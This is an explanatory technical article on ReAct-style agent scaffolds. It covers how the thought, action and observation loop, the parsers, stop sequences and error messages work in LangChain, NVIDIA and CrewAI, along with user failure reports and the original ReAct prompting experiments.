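# ReAct-style agent scaffolds: the thought, action and observation loop and how it shapes agent behaviour

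## How the loop works

A ReAct-style agent scaffold is a program that lets a language model work through a task with tools. The model writes a short piece of reasoning, names a tool and gives the tool's input. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and returns the longer text to the model, which writes its next piece of reasoning. The cycle ends when the model writes a final answer or the program reaches its step limit. A tool can be anything a program can call, such as a search engine, a calculator or a company's order database. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) named the pattern after "reason" and "act" and tried it on question answering, fact checking, a text-based household game and a simulated online shop.

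An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop, triggering actions with its output and reading their results. The *scaffold* is the program around the model, including the prompt, the tools, the code that reads the model's output and the rules for continuing or stopping. The model writes a *thought*, which is a piece of reasoning, then an *action*, which is the name of a tool, and an *action input*, which is the argument for that tool. The scaffold then inserts the tool's result as an *observation*. The *scratchpad* collects all of these, and the model rereads it at every step. A *run* is one complete attempt at a task.

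### Why the model needs a program around it

A language model continues text. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, give the standard formula, in which the model assigns a text $W = (w_0, \dots, w_n)$ the probability

$$p(W) = \prod_{j=0}^{n} p(w_j \mid w_{<j})$$

so that each piece of text depends on all the pieces before it. Nothing in this formula opens a database. A model that writes "order_lookup 417" has produced sixteen characters, and they become an action only if some other program recognises them and runs the lookup. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) called that other program "an extra layer of software". The same is true of models whose developers trained them to use tools: as Wolfe, in *AI Agents from First Principles*, explains, a tool call is a stretch of ordinary output until a program halts the model and reads the call.

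### One cycle

The scaffold begins by building a prompt. LangChain, an open-source library for building applications on language models, publishes a compact version containing a list of tools with descriptions, instructions about the format, the user's question and the scratchpad, which is empty at the start. The descriptions are the model's only information about the tools. In an example from IBM, the description of a Wikipedia tool covers what the tool is good for and what kind of input it takes.

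The model then writes until it produces a *stop sequence*, a string at which the scaffold halts it. LangChain uses a new line followed by "Observation". The format instructions show an observation after every action input, so without the stop sequence, a model that continues the pattern would write a *fabricated observation*, one that no tool produced.

A model can make up an observation, as happened with an early script that Willison posted in March 2023 in *A simple Python implementation of the ReAct pattern for LLMs*. The script has no stop sequence and relies on an instruction to write "PAUSE" after each action. In one sample run, Willison asked whether he had been to Madagascar. The search tool returned a blog post in which he mentions adding a museum in Antananarivo to a website about niche museums. The model began its next output with its own "Observation:" line, which said he had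 visited the museum, and answered yes, although the text returned by the tool doesn't mention a visit.

After the model stops, a *parser*, the code that extracts a tool name and input from the text, checks for one of two formats. LangChain's *agent* module accepts a thought followed by "Action:" and "Action Input:", or a thought followed by "Final Answer:". If the parser can extract neither, the output is a *malformed action*, which frameworks handle differently. If it finds an action, the scaffold runs the tool and extends the scratchpad. LangChain adds the model's text, then "Observation: " and the tool's result, then "Thought: ", so the model starts each new step with the heading for a thought already in place.

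In pseudocode:

```
scratchpad = ""
repeat up to max_steps times:
    prompt = tools + format + question + "Thought:" + scratchpad
    text   = model(prompt, stop at "\nObservation")
    step   = parse(text)
    if step is a final answer:
        return step.answer
    result = run(step.action, step.action_input)
    scratchpad += text + "\nObservation: " + result + "\nThought: "
return "no answer within the step limit"
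```

Only the step limit guarantees that the loop ends. Willison's script allows five turns. Yao and colleagues allowed seven steps for questions that need several Wikipedia articles and five for fact checking, because they found that more steps did not help. Among their runs with correct answers, only 0.84% on the question-answering task took all seven steps, and 1.33% on the fact-checking task took all five.

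### Order 417, step by step

Suppose a shop gives an agent two tools, `order_lookup` and `calculator`, and a clerk wants to know how many boxes an order will fill. Order 417 contains 260 tiles and a box holds 12. The first prompt, in LangChain's layout but with shorter wording, could be this:

```
Answer the question. These tools are available:

order_lookup: gives the contents of an order. Input: an order number.
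calculator: works out an arithmetic expression. Input: the expression.

Write in this format:

Thought: what to do next
Action: one of [order_lookup, calculator]
Action Input: the input for the tool
Observation: the tool's result
(repeat these four lines as needed)
Thought: I can answer now
Final Answer: the answer

Question: How many boxes does order 417 need if a box holds 12 tiles?
Thought:
```

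The text breaks off after "Thought:", and the model continues from there:

```
I need to know how many tiles order 417 contains.
Action: order_lookup
Action Input: 417
```

The likeliest continuation is a new line with the word "Observation", and there the scaffold halts the model. The parser extracts the action `order_lookup` and the input `417`. The scaffold runs the lookup, gets back `260 tiles`, and calls the model a second time. The tools, format and question are the same as before, but the prompt now ends like this:

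```
Thought: I need to know how many tiles order 417 contains.
Action: order_lookup
Action Input: 417
Observation: 260 tiles
Thought:
```

The model writes:

```
The order has 260 tiles and a box holds 12, so I divide.
Action: calculator
Action Input: 260 / 12
```

The calculator returns `21.67`, and the scaffold appends it in the same way. On the third call the model reads everything that has happened so far:

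```
Thought: I need to know how many tiles order 417 contains.
Action: order_lookup
Action Input: 417
Observation: 260 tiles
Thought: The order has 260 tiles and a box holds 12, so I divide.
Action: calculator
Action Input: 260 / 12
Observation: 21.67
Thought:
```

It continues:

```
21 boxes hold 252 tiles, which leaves 8 over. The order needs 22 boxes.
Final Answer: 22 boxes
```

The parser finds "Final Answer:", and the scaffold returns "22 boxes" to the clerk. The run took three model calls and two tool calls.

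In this run, the model rounded 21.67 up to 22 in a thought and copied the number 260 from the observation into the calculator's input. It did both without a tool, and the scaffold checks neither. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that scratchpads preserve intermediate results but do not validate the move from one state to the next.

If the model had called the calculator before it knew the quantity, it might have written `[order quantity] / 12`. This action is well formed but contains a *placeholder input*, a stand-in for the real value. A calculator will reject it, and the error message becomes the next observation. The model might instead have written `240 / 12`, using an *invented input*, a plausible and specific value that appears nowhere in the request or the observations. The calculator accepts this and returns 20, so the run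 looks healthier from the scaffold's side than the one with the error message, even though the clerk packs two boxes too few.

### The formal statement

Yao and colleagues describe the loop in the language of decision theory and reinforcement learning. At time $t$ an agent receives an observation $o_t$ from its environment and takes an action $a_t$ from a set $\mathcal{A}$ of possible actions. It chooses by a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, a rule that assigns each action a probability given the context

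$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

which is the whole history up to that moment. Their change is to enlarge the set of actions to

$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language. A thought is then an action $\hat{a}_t$ that lies in $\mathcal{L}$. The environment does not react to it and sends nothing back, so the only update is

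$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$$

After an ordinary action the context also gains the environment's reply, and becomes $(c_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$. In the order 417 run, $c_1$ is the question. The first thought turns it into $c_2$, which is the question plus one sentence. The lookup turns $c_2$ into $c_3$, which also holds the action and "260 tiles". (The definition counts a thought and an action as two moves. In LangChain's scaffold the model writes both in one call.)

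A thought therefore changes the context and nothing else. It can still alter the rest of the run, because the model chooses its next action in the light of the new context. Write $z$ for a thought and $a$ for the action after it. By the same chain rule as in the formula for $p(W)$,

$$\pi(z, a \mid c) = \pi(z \mid c)\,\pi(a \mid c, z)$$

Given a context $c$, the model draws its action from $\pi(a \mid c)$ if it writes no thought, and from $\pi(a \mid c, z)$ if it first writes a thought $z$. Yao and colleagues expect the thought to help when the step from context to action is "highly implicit" and takes a lot of computation, since the model can do part of that computation in writing. If $\pi(a \mid c, z)$ is the same for every $z$, the thought has no effect on the action. Only experiments can show which case holds for a given model and task.

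In a blog post about *ReAct*, Yao and Cao (2022) loosely describe reasoning traces as affecting "the internal state of the model". The model's weights stay fixed throughout a run, and only its input text changes from one step to the next.

Adding language to the action set makes learning harder, because the space of language is unlimited and an agent would struggle to learn from scratch which sentences help. Yao and colleagues therefore used Google's PaLM-540B, which had already learned to produce plausible text, and put a few *exemplars* in its prompt. These were example runs, complete with thoughts, that people had written by hand. The prompt had six for the multi-article questions and three for fact checking. Some of the thoughts split the question into searches, some pull a date out of an article, and one compares two years ("1844 < 1989").

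### Dense and sparse thoughts

For question answering and fact checking, every exemplar has a thought before every action. Yao and colleagues call these *dense* thoughts. The order 417 run also has dense thoughts, and LangChain's format encourages them in every run because the scaffold writes "Thought:" at the start of each step.

In the household game ALFWorld, a player might have to find a lamp and examine a sheet of paper under it. One task can have more than 50 locations and take an expert more than 50 steps. Most of those steps are routine, like walking to the next desk, so the exemplars contain *sparse* thoughts, written at points where the player breaks down the goal, finishes a subgoal, picks the next one or considers where an object is likely to be. The model's own output, not a fixed schedule, determines when a thought appears.

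*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), a critical study of the method, describes how the ALFWorld prompts fit thoughts into the loop. "Think" is one of the actions the model can take, alongside moving and picking things up, and it gets the reply "OK". Strictly, that reply is an observation, which the formal definition says a thought never receives. But the reply is the same whatever the thought was, so it carries no information, and the definition still holds in substance.

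In a dense run, an action without a preceding thought departs from the format. Such actions are normal in a sparse run, so a missing thought there is weak evidence of whether the model followed its prompt.

### Where the loop came from

Each part of the loop existed before 2022 was out, mostly in systems that lacked one of the others.

Letting a model write out its work goes back at least to *Show Your Work*, in which Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write intermediate steps into a "scratchpad" before answering. A model that must answer at once has a fixed amount of computation, however hard the problem. With a scratchpad, it can spend more text on harder problems and look back at earlier results instead of holding them all internally. To add 29 and 57, the model writes that 9 and 7 make 6 with a carry of 1, adds the tens and the carry, and then gives 86. On evaluating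 polynomials, the scratchpad raised the share of correct answers from 31.8% to 50.7% with training, and from 8.8% to 20.1% when the model saw only four examples in its prompt. In an agent scaffold, the word "scratchpad" now also covers tool output, which makes up half of the contents.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei and colleagues described in 2022, uses the prompt to get a model to reason step by step, without special training. Yao and colleagues objected that such reasoning is "a static black box". If the model misremembers a fact early on, it receives no outside information that could correct the mistake.

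Other researchers had models act without writing down any reasoning. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-based web browser. The model issued commands, such as searching or clicking a link, and a program carried them out. The program ignored any other text but still counted it against the model's allowance of actions. This is close to a modern scaffold, except that each step began with a fresh context in which a written summary was the only record of earlier steps. Training also required about 6,000 human demonstrations, since an untrained model would not produce commands in the valid format. A ReAct prompt specifies the format with a handful of exemplars or a few lines of instructions.

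Ahn and colleagues avoided parsing altogether in SayCan, a system that controlled a kitchen robot with a fixed list of skills, each with a short description like "find a sponge". They had noticed that a model left to write freely sometimes proposed things the robot could not do, or wrote in a form that was hard to split into steps. So they had the model score every description as a possible next line. The system multiplied each score by an estimate of the robot's chance of success from where it stood, carried out the skill with the highest result, added its description to the text, and repeated this until the top choice was "done". This design cannot produce a malformed action. However, someone has to list every action in advance, which is feasible for a robot's skills but not for search queries.

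SayCan's language model received no feedback on what happened after a skill ran. In *Inner Monologue*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) added feedback to the prompt after each action. This included whether the action had succeeded, which objects were in view, and how a person had answered a question. They tested this on a simulated robot arm, with noise deliberately added to its camera and movements. The arm succeeded at putting blocks in bowls of the same colour in 56% of trials when the model received only a list of objects, in 70% when it also received success reports, and in 82% when it received the object list and a description of progress so far.

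Yao and colleagues acknowledge Inner Monologue as the closest earlier work. They argue that its "monologue" consists of observations and unmet goals, with little real thought, and they present ReAct as the first closed loop to combine reasoning and action with a large language model. That claim looks slightly too broad, because Huang and colleagues report adding chain-of-thought reasoning to the Inner Monologue variant with progress descriptions, the one that reached 82%. ReAct added the freedom to write any kind of thought at any point, and a format general enough to work on both Wikipedia and a shopping site.

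The separate line for the action input has another source. The agents of Yao and colleagues put the tool and its argument together, as in `Search[Colorado orogeny]`. In *MRKL Systems*, Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022) at AI21 Labs had meanwhile described a design in which a router passes each request to a suitable module, such as a calculator or a database. They treated extracting the arguments from the text as a separate problem. In their tests, the calculator did all the arithmetic, so every error came from giving it the wrong numbers or the wrong operation. A router trained on sums written in digits made no errors on new sums in digits, but its accuracy fell to 15.6% when the numbers were written as words.

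Karpas and colleagues solved this with more training. LangChain's developers, who describe one of their agents as an attempt to implement MRKL, instead used a prompt that puts "Action:" on one line and "Action Input:" on the next. They named the agent type "zero-shot ReAct description" because its prompt has instructions but no examples. The best-known "ReAct format" is therefore a hybrid of two papers. Yao, Zhao and colleagues, the ReAct researchers, seem not to mind, since *ReAct Prompting*, the page for their released code, refers people with other tasks to LangChain's version.

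### Three meanings of "ReAct"

With this history the name has come to mean at least three things, and people often use it without saying which.

ReAct can mean just the loop. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper about a personal AI agent, defines it as the repeating cycle of thought, action and observation, without specifying how the model expresses the action. Willison's script is ReAct in this sense, although he uses his own format. It puts the tool and input on one line, as in `Action: calculate: 15 * 25`, and has no "Final Answer:" label.

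"ReAct-style" can mean the text format with its labels and parser, which is how LangChain uses the term. An action in this format is a *written action*, ordinary text in a shape that the prompt describes. A *native tool call* instead uses a structured format that the model's developers trained it on and that its interface reads directly. An agent can run the same loop with either. LangChain's reference page for *create_react_agent*, the function that builds the text-format agent, now recommends a newer function. It warns that this implementation of the loop, though not the loop itself, is older and poorly suited to production.

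"ReAct" can also mean the instruction to reason before acting. Yao and colleagues use it in this sense when they compare "ReAct" with "Act". They made the Act prompts by deleting the thoughts from the ReAct exemplars and keeping the actions and observations. Both agents run in a loop and use tools, so any difference between their results comes from the thoughts. When the researchers compare ReAct with chain-of-thought prompting, both methods include reasoning but only ReAct can look things up, so a better or worse score for ReAct means something different in that comparison.

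An agent can produce no thoughts even when its prompt asks for them. In the tutorial *ReAct*, the developer Fareed Khan built an agent with `create_react_agent` and a prompt that explicitly asked for thoughts. The agent called its tools, but the recorded run contained no thoughts. Khan observed that models such as Llama 3.3 70B will send a tool call and leave the accompanying text empty. He rebuilt the agent with a separate thinking step in which the model has no tools and can only write.

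## What framework code requires of the model's text

Khan's agent left out its thoughts and still called its tools. An agent that writes its actions as ordinary text can do the same, because the LangChain code that parses such text searches only for an action or an answer. The code checks some details of their form strictly and ignores others.

The framework code is public, so anyone can trace a piece of text through it and find out exactly what the framework will do. The code doesn't show how often a model writes such text, and the many public complaints from people whose agents had trouble with it help only a little with that.

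### The parser, line by line

LangChain's parser for this format takes one output from the model and returns one action or one answer. It first checks whether the string "Final Answer:" occurs anywhere in the output. Then it searches for an action with a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings. In simpler notation, the pattern is:

```
Action <number>: TOOL NAME
Action <number> Input <number>: TOOL INPUT
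```

The numbers, the line break and the spaces between the parts are optional. "Action:" and "Action 2:" both match, but "action:" with a lowercase "a" does not. The pattern captures the text before the first "Action Input:" as the tool's name and everything after it as the input. The input extends to the end of the output because LangChain runs the search in a mode that lets matches cross line breaks.

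The rest of the parser decides what to do with the two results. In simplified form:

```
answer = output contains "Final Answer:"
match  = search(pattern, output)

if match and answer:     error: both a final answer and an action
if match:                return the tool name and the input
if answer:               return the text after the last "Final Answer:"
if no "Action:":         error: missing "Action:"
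if no "Action Input:":   error: missing "Action Input:"
otherwise:               error: could not parse
```

The code can reach the last line if the model writes both labels but puts the input above the action. None of these checks tests for "Thought:", although the first "missing" message mentions it. That message reads "Invalid Format: Missing 'Action:' after 'Thought:", without the final single quotation mark.

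### Order 417 through the parser

The first step of the order 417 run passes:

```
I need to know how many tiles order 417 contains.
Action: order_lookup
Action Input: 417
```

The parser returns the tool name `order_lookup` and the input `417`. It returns the same values if the model leaves out the first line. If the model writes only the first line, the parser gives the missing-action error, even though that line is a valid thought.

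Suppose the model writes `Action: order_lookup(417)` and stops. A programmer would understand this, and it is close to the `Search[...]` form in the original ReAct prompts, but the parser returns the missing-input error because the pattern requires "Action Input:". The same requirement explains a rule in NVIDIA's *Configure the ReAct Agent*, the documentation for a similar agent in the company's NeMo Agent toolkit. The sample prompt there has the model write "Action Input: None" when a tool needs no input.

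Now suppose the model names a tool and answers in the same output:

```
Action: order_lookup
Action Input: 417
Final Answer: 20 boxes
```

This is an error, and sensibly so, since the lookup has not run yet. But with the input in brackets, the outcome changes:

```
Action: order_lookup(417)
Final Answer: 20 boxes
```

The pattern no longer matches and the output contains "Final Answer:", so the parser returns "20 boxes" as a finished answer. No lookup runs and no error appears. The clerk receives this answer even though the parser rejected the better-formed of the two outputs. The parser can also reject a correct action if the thought merely mentions "Final Answer:", colon included, because it checks the whole output for that label.

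LangChain has another parser, for its MRKL agent, that reads practically the same format but handles this case differently. If the answer comes before the action, it returns the answer up to the next blank line, and a comment in the code calls the later action a "hallucination". If there is no blank line, Python's search function returns −1, which as an end point means "all but the last character". The clerk would then receive "22 boxes" followed by the action and its input, with 417 cut to 41.

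The next variant can occur when nothing halts the model after its action input:

```
Action: order_lookup
Action Input: 417
Observation: 240 tiles
Thought: 240 / 12 is 20, so the order needs 20 boxes.
```

The model fabricated the observation. The parser finds a valid action and takes everything after "Action Input:" as the input, so `order_lookup` receives three lines of text instead of a number. A strict tool will return an error, while a search engine would probably search for the whole passage. In either case, LangChain copies the model's full output into the scratchpad and adds the tool's real result below it. Even if the tool extracts 417 and returns "260 tiles", the model then reads two observations for one lookup, in the same format, with the false one first.

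The last variant is the placeholder:

```
Action: calculator
Action Input: [order quantity] / 12
```

The parser returns the tool name `calculator` and the input `[order quantity] / 12`. It would handle `240 / 12` or any other text the same way. It has no list of tools, no record of earlier observations and no description of what a calculator accepts, so it can check only the form of the text. By default, NVIDIA's agent also adds each tool's input schema to the tool's description and asks for arguments as a valid object in JSON, a common notation for structured data, but a placeholder inside quotation marks is also valid JSON.

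The parser can also damage an input that was correct. It strips spaces and then double quotation marks from both ends, which turns `"417"` into `417` and does no harm. But if the tool is a database and the input is

```
SELECT tiles FROM orders WHERE id = "417"
```

the parser removes the final quotation mark and the query fails. The sister parser makes an exception for inputs that begin with "SELECT ", presumably because someone ran into this. With the single-input parser, the database's error message becomes the next observation, and the run looks as if the model had written bad SQL.

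### Which errors the model reads

By default, the model reads none of the parser's errors. LangChain's AgentExecutor, the part of the scaffold that runs the loop, raises a program error and the run ends. A developer who wants the model to try again has to change a setting. As LangChain's *handle_parsing_errors* page explains, this setting can be true, a fixed message, or a function that composes a message for each error. With the value true, the results are as follows:

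| The model's output | Next observation |
|---|---|
| A thought with no action | The message about a missing "Action:" |
| `Action: order_lookup(417)` and no input line | The message about a missing "Action Input:" |
| An action, its input and a final answer | "Invalid or incomplete response" |
| The input line above the action line | "Invalid or incomplete response" |
| A well-formed action with an unknown tool name | A message that lists the valid names |

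*Improving Resilience of MRKL Agent* (Deepak S V, 2023) added the two specific messages in May 2023 because models, "especially gpt-3.5-turbo", did not always keep to the format. The other errors never got specific observations like these. LangChain clearly describes what is wrong with output that contains both an action and an answer, but the executor doesn't return that description as the observation. It writes the description into the scratchpad with the faulty output, under the heading "Thought:", which the format reserves for the model's own reasoning. A model that reads closely can find the explanation there.

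After a thought with no action, the scratchpad looks like this:

```
Thought: I need to know how many tiles order 417 contains.
Observation: Invalid Format: Missing 'Action:' after 'Thought:
Thought:
```

The faulty text stays in the prompt, and the attempt counts towards the step limit. The scaffold also puts the label "Observation:" on its error message, so the same label marks both tool results and corrections from the scaffold.

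The parser accepts any tool name, and the executor then compares it with the names of the available tools. If the model writes `look_up_order`, LangChain returns a message saying that this "is not a valid tool" and listing `order_lookup` and `calculator`. It does this regardless of how the developer chose to handle parsing errors. The name must match exactly. If the model uses asterisks to put its labels in bold, the parser's pattern still matches, but some of the asterisks end up in the tool's name and the executor rejects it.

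NVIDIA's agent inherits much of this design, including nearly identical error messages in *nat.agent.react_agent.output_parser*. By default, however, it retries after a parsing error, but only once, to prevent what the documentation calls "infinite hallucination loops". It also retries a failed tool call once.

CrewAI, an open-source framework for teams of agents, words its message in the first person, as though the model had noticed its own mistake. The message begins "I did it wrong", includes a promise not to reuse any tool the agent has already used, and then explains how to give a final answer. It therefore restricts tool use as well as correcting the format. If an agent omits a colon while trying to look up a second, different order, it receives an instruction not to make that lookup.

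Feedback can also fail because of a bug elsewhere in the framework. *Fix format_answer() to re-raise OutputParserError for retry logic (Issue #3771)*, a proposed fix for CrewAI by the AI coding agent Devin (devin-ai-integration), describes a case where the model left out the colons after its labels. A function caught the parser's error and returned the malformed text as the final answer, so the retry code never ran. To a user, it would have looked as if the model had stopped early and output its working notes.

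### When the stop sequence fails

A stop sequence prevents the fabricated observation in the example above, but only if the model writes exactly the expected string. The documentation for LangChain's `create_react_agent` gives this string as "Observation:", whereas the code uses a line break followed by "Observation". If the model continues on the same line, as in `Action Input: 417 Observation: 240 tiles`, it doesn't trigger the stop sequence and keeps generating.

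Dobrovsky, Schekotihin and Burmer (2025), in *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents*, built an agent to help engineers at the chip maker Infineon work out why a device has failed. It used LangChain's ReAct prompt and executor, with tools that searched past jobs and an internal wiki. The Mixtral 8x7B model handled the standard prompt correctly, but the Llama 3 models did not stop at "Observation", which broke the loop. The researchers suspected, but did not confirm, that the cause was a difference in tokenization, the way a model splits text into the units it reads and writes. If the software that halts the model compares those units instead of letters, it can miss a word that has been split differently. To fix the problem, the researchers wrote a second version of the prompt with "Response" in place of "Observation" and added a mechanism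 that switches stop sequences according to the model.

So this agent relied on a word to work that a human reader would see as only a label, and the word had to change when the model changed.

Dobrovsky and colleagues also tried giving the models sample ReAct loops as examples. Output got worse, because the models often copied irrelevant details from them, such as job IDs. In the tile shop, a model given an example about order 305 might look up order 305 when the clerk had asked about 417. The parser would accept the lookup, and so would the database if order 305 exists. The researchers settled on instructions without examples. They describe the tests with examples as early and give no counts, so the tests show that copying happens but not that examples do more harm than good in general.

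Their later evaluation comprised over 2,000 valid runs on 15 questions, with Mixtral scoring each answer from 1 to 5 against a model answer. They report that every configuration ran reliably, though they reran attempts in which a tool or model failed. They also report that ReAct beat an agent that plans all its steps first and revises the plan as it goes. ReAct took 3.5 minutes a run against 14, and its best configuration without document retrieval scored 3.25 against 3.07. On average, though, the planning agent scored higher, 2.83 against 2.63. Mixtral did better than Llama 3 70B inside the ReAct loop and slightly worse inside the planning agent. The evidence that the prompt format caused this reversal is thin, because there were only 15 questions and Mixtral was judging its own answers as well as Llama's.

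A stop sequence can also fail before the model has written anything. *React Agent with GPT-5*, a question on LangChain's forum, reports that the ReAct agent fails with GPT-5 because OpenAI's API rejects the "stop" parameter. The user got GPT-5 to work by switching to LangChain's agent for native tool calls. In *Does gpt 5.4 not support "stop" sequences with the chat.completions api?*, developers describe the same error with a later model, and one points out that the documentation listed only o3 and o4-mini as models that don't support the parameter. GitLab's *AI Gateway 18.3* issue describes the same failure in Duo Chat, a coding assistant built as a ReAct agent, when it uses the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B on Amazon Bedrock. CrewAI's release notes now list a fix for GPT-5.x models.

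These failures are preferable because the developer sees an error immediately. The obvious fix is to turn off the stop sequence, as LangChain's documentation suggests for models that don't support one. The request then goes through, but whether the model stops generating text to let the tool run depends on the model.

The prompt can ask the model to wait for a tool's result. NVIDIA's sample prompt says that a human will run the tools, and it tells the model to wait for the result and not to "assume the response". Willison's "PAUSE" instruction had the same purpose, but it failed in his own sample run. *Official Agent Strategy*, a post on the forum of the application builder Dify, reports that under Dify's official ReAct strategy, GPT-5.1 and 5.2 often wrote out actions and observations as plain text, and sometimes wrote an action and went straight on to the result without a tool call. The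 user wondered whether Dify's internal prompt was the cause, but the post doesn't confirm this.

### Error loops and step limits

If the model repeats a mistake after reading an error message, the scaffold sends the same message again. Raja_Speet, in *Error parsing LLM output, agent will retry*, describes an infinite loop of messages about a missing "Action:" in CrewAI 0.80 with GPT-4o, though only on some runs. In a separate thread, *Error parsing LLM output, agent will retry*, albert_pinto reports the error for output that contains both an action and a final answer. It occurred with Mistral models and Llama 3.2, but not with the older Llama 3. People replying in both threads suggest using a more capable model or rewording the task. Their theory, which nobody in either thread tested, is that a long or forceful task description interferes with the framework's own keywords.

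A retry gives the model almost the same prompt, plus its own faulty output and a line of correction. The correction may help, but the faulty output also becomes an example of what a step in this run looks like. After several failures, the scratchpad holds more bad examples than good ones. This is a plausible reason for the loops, though the reports can't confirm it.

A vague error message makes a mistake even harder to correct. In *LangChain agent not working*, the user Ezhilarasan asked an agent for 10% of 200. The log shows "Invalid or incomplete response" fifteen times, then a notice that the agent had stopped at its limit, which is fifteen steps by default in LangChain. The log omits the model's output, so the original mistake is unknown. Another user got an answer by phrasing a similar question as "Compute the answer to: 25% of 300".

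Victor's post *NeMo Agent Toolkit failed to use OpenAI gpt-oss:20b* reports a failure from August 2025. NVIDIA's agent called the model three times in about four seconds, and the log shows no text from the model for any of the calls. The agent then stopped, and the workflow's final result for the user was the message about a missing "Action:" that was meant to correct the model. Two Gemma 3 models had worked in the same toolkit, and Victor attributed the failure to gpt-oss:20b being "a thinking model".

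LangChain's limit counts every pass through the loop, whether it ends in a tool result or an error message. When a run reaches the limit, the executor by default returns a fixed sentence and discards what the agent had found. A documented option called "generate" instead calls the model one last time for an answer based on the steps so far. If the model responds with another action, the user gets the text of that action as the answer. The option works only with LangChain's older agent classes, and an agent built with `create_react_agent` raises an error when the executor tries to use it.

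The amount of text a model can read at once also limits long runs. LangChain keeps the whole scratchpad unless the developer sets it to drop old steps. Dobrovsky and colleagues had to replace the framework's standard function for creating the agent in order to trim theirs to half of the model's capacity. Trimming avoids a crash, but the model can no longer reread the dropped steps. If those steps included "260 tiles", the model can't copy that number from the scratchpad into its next calculator input.

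### What a user report can establish

Each of these reports shows that a failure can happen with a particular model, framework and version. The reports are especially useful when the published code explains the failure, as it does for the missing-action errors.

Forum threads are poor evidence of how often this happens, because people post only when something breaks. Raja_Speet's "occasionally" could mean one run in five or one in five hundred. Reports also rarely distinguish problems in the model from problems in the framework around it.

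The most careful of the users did count. In *Azure's o3 and o3-mini fail to call CrewAI tool*, one of them ran the same prompt more than 30 times with Claude 4, and the agent called its tool every time. With o3 it failed to. The same user thought that the o3 models seemed to work outside CrewAI and suspected the framework's prompts, while admitting to having no reliable data on this yet. Thirty clean runs sound conclusive, but if the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of 30 successes in a row is

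$$(1-p)^{30}$$

which is still 5% when $p$ is about 9.5%. An agent that fails on one run in eleven could pass this test with some luck, and the test covers only one prompt. Useful rates of malformed actions come from experiments that count every run over many tasks.

### What the maintainers recommend now

LangChain has moved its single-input parser to a package called `langchain-classic`, as LangChain's *react_single_input* page shows. An earlier version of the documentation recommended instead using a function, also called `create_react_agent`, from LangGraph, the company's library for controlling agents step by step. The current documentation recommends `create_agent`.

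LangChain's *OUTPUT PARSING FAILURE* page suggests that people who still get parsing errors first try native tool calls or another structured format, then more precise format instructions, then a more capable model. It also describes agents that depend on such parsers as "legacy".

The loop has survived. LangChain now defines an agent as "a model calling tools in a loop until a given task is complete", which doesn't mention thoughts. In *Is create_agent formally producing a ReAct agent?*, a thread on LangChain's forum, eric-burel asked whether the new create_agent function still contained the loop and was told that it did.

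NVIDIA still documents its text-format agent but warns that it needs careful prompt tuning, that the model sometimes departs from the format, and that an error in an early step can carry through the rest of the run. NVIDIA also says that ReAct agents need more model calls than agents with native tool calls, because they reason again after every result. These extra calls come from the loop, so an agent with native calls makes them too if it waits for each result before choosing its next action. NVIDIA's other criticism, that ReAct agents can't use several tools at once, has more to do with the text format. LangChain's old executor can run several actions at the same time, but the single-input parser never returns more than one.

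Native tool calls remove the need for the regular expression and for the stop sequence at "Observation". They don't check what the input means, so the string `[order quantity] / 12` is as acceptable in a structured field as it is after "Action Input:". `create_agent` also has a looser default limit of 9,999 steps, compared with 15 in the old executor. LangChain advises developers to set a lower limit, or to cap the number of model calls, before putting an agent into production.

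## Prompting experiments: do written thoughts improve actions?

Framework code can prompt a model to write a thought, but reading the code doesn't show whether the thought helps. In the order 417 run, the model might have sent `260 / 12` to the calculator without writing a thought first. To find out, researchers can run the same tasks with and without thoughts.

In 2022, Yao and colleagues tested whether written thoughts improve an agent's actions, and found that they helped a little with factual questions and a lot in games and online shopping. In 2024, a team at Arizona State University edited the thoughts in the same prompts, ran the edited prompts on newer models and concluded that the thoughts barely mattered. The team's results support that conclusion for some of the models it tested but contradict it for others.

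### The 2022 experiments

Yao and colleagues made two kinds of prompt from their PaLM-540B exemplars besides the actions-only ones ("Act"). One kept only the reasoning (a chain-of-thought prompt), and the other kept only the questions and answers.

The questions in HotpotQA need facts from at least two Wikipedia articles, and an answer counts only if it matches the reference exactly. FEVER presents a claim, and the model has to decide whether Wikipedia supports it, refutes it or lacks the information. The percentages of correct answers were:

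| Prompt | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Reasoning only, majority of 21 answers | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| ReAct, then the majority answer if ReAct runs out of steps | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority answer, then ReAct if fewer than half agree | 34.2 | 64.6 |

Adding thoughts to actions raised scores by 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 2.0 on FEVER. Gaps this small take thousands of questions to confirm, and the results have no error bars. On HotpotQA, ReAct also did slightly worse than a model that answered immediately without tools. This was partly because Yao and colleagues had deliberately given it a weak search tool, which returned only the first five sentences of an article or the next sentence containing a given phrase. Combining ReAct with the model's own memory gave the best results,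 but specialised systems trained on the two datasets still scored far higher, with 67.5 on HotpotQA and 89.5 on FEVER.

Thoughts made a much bigger difference in the household game ALFWorld. Each of the six task types had three annotated example runs, and different ordered pairs of these runs made six prompts per type. Over 134 games, the best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71% and the best Act prompt in 45%. Even the worst ReAct prompt reached 48%. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, thoughts raised the success rate from 30.1% to 40.0% over 500 shopping instructions, while human experts succeeded on 59.6%.

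The gap between ReAct's 71% and Act's 45% depends on how the best prompt is chosen. The results by type of task seem to use the best of the six prompts, each with a pair of exemplars, for each type separately. These results average 75% for ReAct and 64% for Act, which shrinks the gap from 26 points to 11. ReAct still won all six matched comparisons, so the thoughts did help PaLM. They may have helped partly by making the agent less dependent on a lucky choice of exemplars.

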